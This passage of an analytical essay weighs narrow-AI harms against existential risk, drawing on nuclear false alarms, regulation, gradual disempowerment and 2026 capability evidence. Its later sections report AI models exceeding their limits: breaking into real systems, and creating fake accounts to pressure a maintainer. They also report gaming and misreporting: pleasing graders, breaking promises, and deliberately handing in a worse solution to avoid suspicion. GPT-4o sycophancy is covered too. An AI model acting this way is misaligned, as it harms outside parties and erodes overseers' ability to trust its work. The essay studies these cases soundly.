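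| Harm to young users | Unknown share of many millions | Depression, self-harm | Possible for many, but not all | Possible but slow | Companies that profit | Court findings and surveys; weak evidence on ranking |
| Wrongful decisions | Tens of thousands in the largest cases | Bankruptcy, jail, death | Often partial | Possible once someone finds the error | Agencies that defend their decisions | Strong documentary evidence |
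| Job loss | Possibly millions | Lost earnings, shorter lives | Slow for individuals | Possible if change is gradual | Employers who save money | Early and disputed statistics on AI; strong evidence on layoffs |
| Misaligned superintelligence | Everyone, including future generations | Death or permanent loss of power | Very unlikely | Possible only with weaker systems | The system itself | Some experiments, but mostly inference |

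The present harms can be permanent for individuals, but none comes close to being unrecoverable for humanity. They also differ from the risk in the last row in who resists correction. Michigan fought its wrongly accused residents in court until 2022, and Meta is appealing against verdicts about its apps. Governments and companies are powerful and can delay correction, but courts, voters and journalists have long experience of dealing with them. A superintelligence might plan better than everyone trying to stop it.

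The technical fault can be the same in both cases. The health-care algorithm and Bostrom's solar-system calculator both optimize for a target that leaves out what people care about. But the health-care algorithm did nothing to stop researchers and its manufacturer from trying a new target, because it could not detect them. The stupidity that caused the harm also made the algorithm safer in this respect.

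This comparison supports the claim that narrow AI endangers people without endangering humanity, at least when each harm is considered separately. It does not show that the superintelligence in the last row will ever exist. A reader who rejects any step of the argument for a risk from superintelligence can still accept the criteria.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels

Many writers divide the subject into "near-term" harms, such as biased software, and "long-term" risks, such as superintelligence. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that these labels combine four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects occur, how certain they are and how extreme they are. Writers often switch between these meanings. One guide, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how capable the AI would have to be.

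The four do not always go together. A simple system can have effects that last for generations, for example if biased decisions about credit and jobs entrench inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers neglect such effects because the effects fit neither label. An extreme risk can also be immediate. An all-out nuclear war, which Bostrom counts as an existential risk, could start today with existing weapons. Some heads of AI companies have predicted human-level AI within a few years, and if they are right, the dangers of very advanced AI are near-term too.

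The confusion has led the two sides to talk past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was not a threat to humanity, citing a survey in which most experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument had never assumed it was coming soon. A distant danger can still be real, though its distance may affect how much people can usefully do about it now.

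Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, made that practical point when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His argument concerns timing and whether early work can help. It does not show that the danger would be small once it arrived, or that people could recover from it. The six criteria do not include a date because the labels make it easy to mistake an argument about timing for one about severity.

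### Where regulators and companies draw the line

Official bodies rarely use "existential" as a category. The European Union's AI Act instead refers to "systemic risk", which Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) examine in detail in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Under the Act, a systemic risk comes from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things such as public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

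The Act sets a much lower bar than Bostrom or Ord. Its examples include major accidents, discriminatory content, damage to democratic processes, help with making weapons, and models that copy themselves. A chain reaction that affected a single city could qualify. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic documents and found 13 categories of systemic risk, from discrimination and environmental damage to loss of control, but did not assess how plausible each one was.

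The Act's category is also narrower in that it applies only to general-purpose models, so software like MiDAS falls outside it whatever damage it does. The Digital Services Act uses the same phrase for a separate set of risks from large platforms.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers of the most capable models can comply with the AI Act. The code names four systemic risks that they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Job loss is not among them. The code also treats a harm as more likely to be systemic if it is difficult or impossible to reverse, which is close to the criterion of recoverability.

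The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review by experts from many countries led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by their cause. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and deliberate manipulation. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers, which may waste a few hours, and loss of control, which might be irreversible. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. These categories help governments choose a remedy, but a risk's category is a poor guide to how bad it could get.

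AI companies set their own thresholds, and in 2025 two of them moved in opposite directions on manipulation. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework and chose to handle it through rules on how its models behave and how customers may use them. The revised framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

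OpenAI said it would track a capability only if the potential harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is far more harm than any single case of wrongful decisions, but far less than an existential catastrophe.

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially and systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm.

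OpenAI's requirement that harm be sudden or irreversible makes sense if people can notice a campaign of persuasion and answer it in time. Gauthier and colleagues tested a recommender on X, not a chatbot, but the asymmetry they found suggests that slow influence may be harder to reverse than OpenAI's criteria imply.

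## Could narrow AI endanger everyone after all?

Alan Bundy's argument that dumb machines endanger individuals but not humanity, which he published in Communications of the ACM in 2017, has four steps:

1. AI systems are very good at small tasks and incompetent at everything else.
2. People who see a machine excel at one task assume that it is competent at others.
3. They therefore use machines in situations that the machines can't handle, and the errors hurt people.
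4. These errors threaten individuals, not humanity.

The false fraud findings in Michigan and the wrongful arrests in Florida and Maryland fit the first three steps well. But the conclusion doesn't follow from those steps, because the damage an error does depends on what the machine controls. A program that processes only radar signals could kill millions if it could also launch missiles. Bundy recognized this and made an exception for a dumb machine with the autonomy to use weapons of mass destruction.

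The argument also depends on judging each error separately. Even if no single error could destroy humanity, many together might weaken a society until it could no longer recover. Narrow AI could therefore endanger the species through one catastrophe or through the combined effect of smaller harms.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Bundy's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan proposed in March 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers in space would destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for a person to approve the decision. Bundy and many other computer scientists warned that the system would probably react to a false alarm and start a nuclear war. Scientists at the British defence ministry admitted to his group that they agreed.

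Warning systems had already made such mistakes. In October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland reported the rising moon as a missile attack. Bundy mentions that a flock of geese set off another alarm. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live American system, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers then checked the satellites and radars and found no launch.

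The best-known case came on 26 September 1983, six months after Reagan's proposal, when a Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American missiles after picking up sunlight reflected off clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and partly because he did not trust the new system.

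None of these systems used what engineers would now call AI, but they failed in the way Falk describes. They had an adequate model of a missile launch and applied it to the moon or a cloud.

People caught every one of these errors, which is some evidence that human checks work. But Petrov's distrust of the machine helped him, and officers would trust a more accurate machine more. If an old system raises ten false alarms in a decade and officers believe one false alarm in 1,000, the expected number of mistaken responses is 0.01. If a better system raises only one false alarm in a decade but officers believe one in 20, the expected number is 0.05, five times as high. These figures are hypothetical, but automation bias is real, and it misled even experienced radiologists.

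Engineers would also struggle to show that the better system really was better. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that there is little data for training or testing AI in nuclear command. Nobody has records of a real missile attack on a nuclear power, so developers must rely on simulations, and a system that does well in those may fail in a crisis.

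### What nuclear states have agreed

No government is known to have given a machine sole power to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union came close in the 1980s with Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to later accounts, a few officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision.

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France and Britain have made similar statements. A year later the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of all nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution is not legally binding, and none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. Mennesson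 and Harjani report that Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first, while the United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the benefits of AI in nuclear command. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Presidents Xi and Trump discussed AI in Washington in September 2026. In their accounts of the meeting, China said that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these arrangements include no means of enforcement or verification, and compares them to the voluntary measures that reduced misunderstandings during the Cold War.

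Meanwhile, older safeguards have weakened. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It adds that governments readily disavow the idea of an algorithm that launches missiles by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

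Even a binding promise of human control would cover only the last step, the decision itself. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball calls human control necessary but insufficient, because AI can leave a leader less time to decide and fewer options to consider. A president who sees a screen full of incoming missiles and has ten minutes to choose from a list of three responses would still satisfy every statement governments have made so far.

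Bundy's exception therefore covers only part of the danger. He imagined a dumb machine with the authority to fire, but one that only gives advice could also start a war if the people it advises have no time or means to check it. A defender of human control could reply that commanders have independent sensors and strong reasons to hesitate, as they did in 1979. That defence depends on the checks staying independent. If the same AI interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single error may produce both confirmations.

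### When machines react to each other

The computer scientist Mark Bishop reached a conclusion like Bundy's in 2014, in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a reply to Stephen Hawking's warning about superintelligence. Bishop argued that computers would never match the human mind because they lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The claim about mathematics now looks weaker, because AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. But Bishop also feared that poorly designed autonomous weapons would escalate a conflict when they faced each other, and that warning doesn't depend on his claim about mathematics. He concluded that AI could be an existential threat without ever becoming more intelligent than people.

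Financial markets have already had a failure of this kind. On 6 May 2010 an American investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the stock market, worth about $4.1 billion. According to US market regulators, the program was set to keep its sales at 9 per cent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. This raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster. The Dow Jones index lost about 600 points in five minutes.

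Trading volume was a proxy for the number of willing buyers, and it failed when machines passed the same contracts back and forth. Each program followed its designers' instructions, but nobody had planned how the programs would interact.

The market regained most of those 600 points within about 20 minutes. A simple automatic rule at the exchange helped stop the crash by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds, which was long enough for other buyers to return. The exchanges later undid some of the damage by cancelling more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

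Kimball wants nuclear states to discuss similar "firebreaks", automatic limits that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time. But a pause is harder to arrange in war than on an exchange, because no referee can stop both sides at once and whoever pauses first may fear losing. An explosion also can't be cancelled afterward, as a trade can. The flash crash is good evidence that interacting programs can fail within minutes, but weak evidence that armies would let such a failure reach their nuclear weapons.

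### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are narrow AI programs trained on biological data. Some predict a protein's shape, and others propose new proteins that might do a particular job. Scientists use them to develop medicines, but somebody might misuse them to help make a disease more dangerous.

Bundy's argument is about errors, so it doesn't cover this case. A design tool that helped an attacker would be working correctly, and its restriction to biology would not protect anyone, because the attacker would supply the purpose.

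Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, call this danger speculative. An attacker with a computer design for a pathogen would still need the skill, equipment and materials to make it, and a way to test it. Few groups would want a disease that could kill their own members. But technology may make the laboratory work easier, and one success could be enough. A government weapons programme would already have the skills, and its pathogen could escape by accident. International safeguards are also weak. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Ord's point that the Biological Weapons Convention has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

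### How small yearly risks add up

A disaster that is unlikely in any one year can be likely over a lifetime. If the risk is p each year and stays the same, then:

risk over n years = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

Nobody knows the yearly risk of nuclear war, and history is a poor guide to it. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of getting from 1949, when a second country acquired the bomb, to 2026 without a nuclear war. At 5 per cent, the chance would have been only 2 per cent. The absence of a nuclear war therefore suggests that the average risk has been well below 5 per cent, but we can't tell from it whether the risk has been 1 per cent or much smaller.

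In reality the risk also changes from year to year. It was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in the mid-1990s. This matters for AI because a false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. In 1960, officers doubted a missile warning set off by the moon partly because the Soviet leader was visiting New York.

### Would a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic be existential?

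A nuclear war could kill most people without meeting Bostrom's or Ord's definition. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that smoke from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Perhaps two or three billion would survive, many of them in places such as Australia where farming could continue. The estimate depends on how much smoke burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, and scientists disagree about that amount.

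It is even less certain whether the survivors could rebuild. They would have books, tools and scattered experts, but people have already used much of the coal and oil that is easy to reach. Ord, like Bostrom, counts nuclear war as an existential risk, but he puts the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at only about one in 1,000.

Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is much higher, about one in 30. A pandemic can spread by itself to places that no missile would target. But to cause extinction, it would have to reach islands, submarines and remote villages, and kill or disable nearly everyone there, while people everywhere were trying to avoid it. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the typical specialist gave a 1 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical superforecaster, someone with an excellent record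 of predicting world events, gave 0.01 per cent. These two estimates differ by a factor of 100, so none of the figures deserves much confidence.

Narrow AI could therefore contribute to a catastrophe that killed billions, which is reason enough to keep it away from launch decisions. The catastrophe would be existential only if no surviving group recovered, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### AI as a risk factor

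AI can make a catastrophe more likely without causing it directly. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that increases the chance of an existential catastrophe or makes people less able to respond to one. War between great powers is a standard example, because it could lead countries to use or develop terrible weapons.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI is such a factor even at its current capabilities. An arms race in AI could increase tension between nuclear states and lead developers to neglect safety. Recommender systems that spread misinformation could make people less willing to accept vaccines in a pandemic. If these systems also make politicians less willing to compromise, governments may fail to pass laws on climate change or other dangers.

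Even a small effect can matter. If AI raised the yearly risk of nuclear war from 1 to 1.2 per cent, the risk over 50 years would rise from 39.5 to 45.3 per cent. If only one nuclear war in 50 would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, the added existential risk would be about 0.12 percentage points, or roughly one in 900. People who give great weight to future generations would find that alarming, but others would worry far more about the 5.8-point rise in the risk of any nuclear war.

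Nobody has measured these effects, and some may be tiny or in the opposite direction. Experiments have found that changing a feed has little effect on hostility between parties, and the supposed effect on climate laws depends on several further steps. AI could also help people develop vaccines or monitor treaties. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set the benefits aside, so their paper can't show whether AI increases or reduces existential risk overall.

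They could answer that they set out only to show that the pathways exist, and that a benefit in one area doesn't cancel a danger in another. This is fair, but television, inflation and bad harvests can also make politics angrier and wars more likely, so calling something a risk factor is useful only with some estimate of how much it raises the risk. The arms race is their most convincing example because it involves the states that have the weapons.

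### Harms that build on each other

Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the "decisive" hypothesis and contrasts it with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a possibly modest trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to the buildup of greenhouse gases, in which each emission does little harm.

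Kasirzadeh uses a fictional 2040 to illustrate how the harms of AI could combine. In this scenario, fake images and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals use household devices to attack power grids, states watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. However, the figures are assumptions, and the scenario includes AI agents and AI help with bioterrorism as well as today's narrow systems.

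Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that the total is much worse than the sum of the parts, and the result will be an existential catastrophe. A "polycrisis" is a set of crises that make each other worse.

Bales expects the harms to interact mainly because some of them reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Emergencies use up money and attention, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can buy protection and may see little reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) describes a similar loop, in which overloaded institutions govern AI badly, which adds to the overload.

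A simple model shows why the ability to repair damage matters so much. Suppose that AI does 10 units of new damage to society each year, and that people repair a share k of all existing damage:

damage next year = (1 − k) × damage this year + 10

The damage settles at 10/k. If people repair half of it each year (k = 0.5), it stays at 20 units. If the harms weaken institutions so much that k falls to 0.1, the damage climbs towards 100 units, even though AI does no more new damage each year than before. A society that would collapse at 80 units would reach that level in the fourteenth year.

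Repair was slow in the Dutch and Michigan cases, but both governments kept working, and the errors did not weaken the courts and journalists who exposed them. Harm can also strengthen a society's response. Bales acknowledges that dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation, as plane crashes have done for aviation, but sets such interactions aside to explore how things could go badly.

The claim that the result would be existential needs the most support. Societies have collapsed before, and people elsewhere, or their descendants, built new ones. Bales admits that the existential claim is speculative and says only that it deserves investigation, just as NASA studies failures that may never happen. Kasirzadeh's best reply to the historical argument is that today's economies are much more closely connected, so a collapse might spread everywhere at once. That makes a global collapse more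 plausible than it was in Roman times, but it doesn't explain why nobody would recover over the following centuries.

Bales suggests that the catastrophe might be a stable tyranny instead of a collapse. Disorder could help a small group take power, and AI could help it keep that power. This is the most worrying form of the argument that narrow AI could endanger everyone, because a dictatorship could watch and punish its citizens with tools that each do a single job, such as matching faces, reading messages or flying a drone. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers would not attack the crowds around the Russian parliament. Drones could carry out such an attack without soldiers who might refuse. But the tyranny would be an existential catastrophe only if it lasted and covered the whole world, or enough of it to control the future. Rival states with their own AI would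 be a serious obstacle, and so would disputes over who should succeed the dictator.

### Losing influence gradually

People might also lose control of society without a collapse or a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can strike, protest or refuse an order. If AI can do the work more cheaply, people lose this leverage along with their jobs.

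Narrow AI could endanger everyone without any machine seeking power. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that delays automation falls behind its rivals. As more wealth comes from AI, AI's owners gain political influence, and governments funded by taxes on AI companies have less reason to listen to voters. AI-generated books, news and companions change the culture in which people decide what they want, and each of these economic, political and cultural changes makes the others harder to resist.

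Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may live comfortably, even better than today, while having less and less say over what happens. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford basics such as land and energy because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

The argument differs from the usual concern about unemployment, and current employment figures can't settle it, but it depends on machines replacing nearly all human labour. Kulveit and colleagues themselves contrast AI with earlier automation, which took over narrow tasks and left people with others. Bundy expected narrow systems to automate work as a "coalition", each doing one task while people coordinated them and handled unusual cases. If he was right, employers would still need people, and people would keep some of their power. That power might not be shared widely, though,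 because a few thousand irreplaceable engineers could bargain well for themselves without helping anyone else.

Critics have focused on how people would respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that could stop the decline, such as protest, political movements and conflict. The societies they describe slide towards disaster with little opposition, whereas the thousands of lawsuits against Meta suggest that real societies put up more resistance. But Jedlička doesn't think resistance will necessarily make things safe, and expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious upheaval.

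*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, gives a simpler reply: people will still be able to vote, regulate AI and redistribute its profits. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that governments respect votes partly because they depend on the voters. Oil-rich countries offer a rough test, since their governments can live on oil revenue instead of taxing citizens' work. Many of them are dictatorships, which supports this argument. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens' taxes. Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, however, so its example doesn't show whether democracy would survive if AI filled those roles too.

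People may also have time to react. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. During that period, people would still hold many of the important positions and could decide which of them to keep.

For the loss of influence to be existential, it would also have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence with no realistic way of getting it back. People often delegate decisions without reaching that point, because they keep the power to change the rules or dismiss whoever is in charge. A country that let software set its budget would still be in control if its parliament could overrule the software and had staff who could write a budget without it. If those staff retired and nobody replaced them, parliament would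 keep its legal power but might no longer be able to use it. The country could still train new staff, unless whoever benefited from the software was powerful enough to prevent it.

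## Does the argument still fit the AI of 2026?

Bundy's argument starts from machines that are very good at small tasks and incompetent at everything else. The leading AI systems of 2026 are general-purpose and do some kinds of intellectual work better than the best people.

### What general-purpose systems can do

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year.

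The growth rate is more reliable than the number of hours, because METR has to guess how long many of the longest tasks would take people. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave one model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

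The most striking result is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns a function whose zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof discovered with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

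In Bostrom's 2014 book, a machine turns the solar system into a computer to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude helped to prove the hypothesis without doing anything like that. This is mild evidence that an AI can have great mathematical ability without a drive to acquire resources, but Claude was working with a mathematician, whereas Bostrom's machine was a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

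The same generation of models is much weaker where answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can mark each answer immediately, which is much easier for code and proofs than for the choice of a research direction.

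AI models show the same weakness in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports Naam's results as 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart, at the same success rate, were 33 and 41 times as long.

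These models aren't narrow, though they are better at some tasks than others. Bundy's second step, in which people see a machine excel at one task and assume it is competent at others, may fit them even better than it fitted AlphaGo, because people ask them for medical advice and nobody asked that of a Go program. But anyone defending his conclusion has to show that general-purpose systems lack something else that a threat to humanity would need.

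### The missing danger signs

At the end of 2025, Mohamed El Louadi, one of the two critics who had objected that Good's intelligence explosion lacked empirical confirmation, argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that current models "remain narrow". He also argued that nobody had observed any of three things a catastrophe would require: sustained self-improvement, "autonomous strategic awareness", and lethal misalignment that developers cannot fix.

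El Louadi seems to use "narrow" to mean that the models have no aims of their own and improve only when people improve them. This is a more serious claim than saying that they can do only one kind of task, which was already false in 2025.

On self-improvement, El Louadi argued that people had devised every major advance in AI design between 2023 and 2025, and that progress was getting more expensive. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion in five years, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. The MMLU scores are poor evidence of a slowdown, because gains have to shrink as scores approach 100 per cent.

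Anthropic gave outside evaluators unusual access to its research for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes their main conclusion: capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check their reasoning. The evaluators also reported considerable uncertainty about how to interpret what they saw.

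AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI has to supply more research labour, the extra labour has to produce more research even if computing power for experiments stays limited, and the research has to produce better AI. Davidson thinks the evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first link, but that a shortage of computing power could still weaken the second. In the series that described Good's explosion, r may be higher than sceptics thought, but nobody has shown that it is 1 or more.

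So the first of El Louadi's signs has partly appeared. El Louadi had written that data up to 2025 could not rule out a later acceleration.

### Break-ins during security tests

El Louadi does not define strategic awareness, but a system with it would presumably recognize its situation and plan accordingly. Several events in 2026 bear on whether any model has it.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their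 models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

The four cases look more like Falk's stupidity of judgement than like strategic awareness. Claude had an adequate concept of a simulation but applied it to the real internet.

But mistaking the real world for a simulation cannot explain everything. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran a test in which a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. It later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

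These incidents show that current models can carry out plans against real targets and deceive people along the way, but not that models choose their own goals. Testers had set the tasks, and the British test ran with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. None of the accounts describes a model trying to gain lasting power or to avoid being shut down. The incidents are also too few to show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

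### Learning to please the grader

An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety research organization, provides better evidence about motives. Developers often train a model by having an automatic grader score its work. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

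Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by giving models false beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished by any means. Each model then got a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and the way to finish the task was to break that promise.

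| Version of the model | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tried harmless questions about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, and the later versions again sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders and didn't mention the grader, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little during training. So training had not just made the model more responsive to authority in general.

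The evidence comes from a single training run of one family of models. The versions tested had not received safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were short, and on two of the four main programming test sets, grader-pleasing grew less, and less consistently. Teaching a model false beliefs might also change it in unintended ways. The experiment also does not show why a model follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader change its behaviour, whether it treats reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

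They also cite an Anthropic report of a Claude model that gained unauthorized access to the answers to a test. It deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This is only one case, but it is closer to strategic awareness than the break-ins are, because the model took account of how people would react to its work.

El Louadi's third sign, lethal misalignment that nobody can fix, has not appeared. Nothing in these accounts was lethal, and newer Claude models attacked less often when the British institute replayed its scenario. El Louadi also wrote that standard techniques had cut measured rates of catastrophic failure by orders of magnitude. But measured rates will also fall if models behave well when they expect a grader to reward it. The newer Claude models more often said they were being tested, so they may have attacked less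 because they were safer, or only because they were better at recognizing a test.

### From likes to grades

A feed that optimizes for engagement and a model that optimizes for passing its grader's checks both follow a proxy objective. Facebook wanted worthwhile conversations but rewarded comments, which arguments also produce. OpenAI's developers wanted honest, working code but rewarded code that passed the grader's checks.

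ChatGPT has even had a version of the "like". In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's model at the time, and it began to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the other rewards that limited flattery. The update had done well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it even though a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

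The table compares Facebook's 2018 ranker with a language model that works as an agent.

| | Facebook's ranker | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy objective | Weighted likes, reactions and comments | A grader's score or users' ratings |
| Planning | Predicts the next reactions | Can plan and carry out tasks lasting hours |
| Awareness of its situation | Has no information about its makers or its formula | Can reason about who is grading it and what they reward |
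| Ability to act | Puts posts in order | Can write and run programs, send messages and use other software |

The middle two rows matter most for correcting a system. When Facebook set the weight of the angry face to zero, the ranker used the new formula. It could not have behaved differently for the engineers than for the public, because it had no way to distinguish them.

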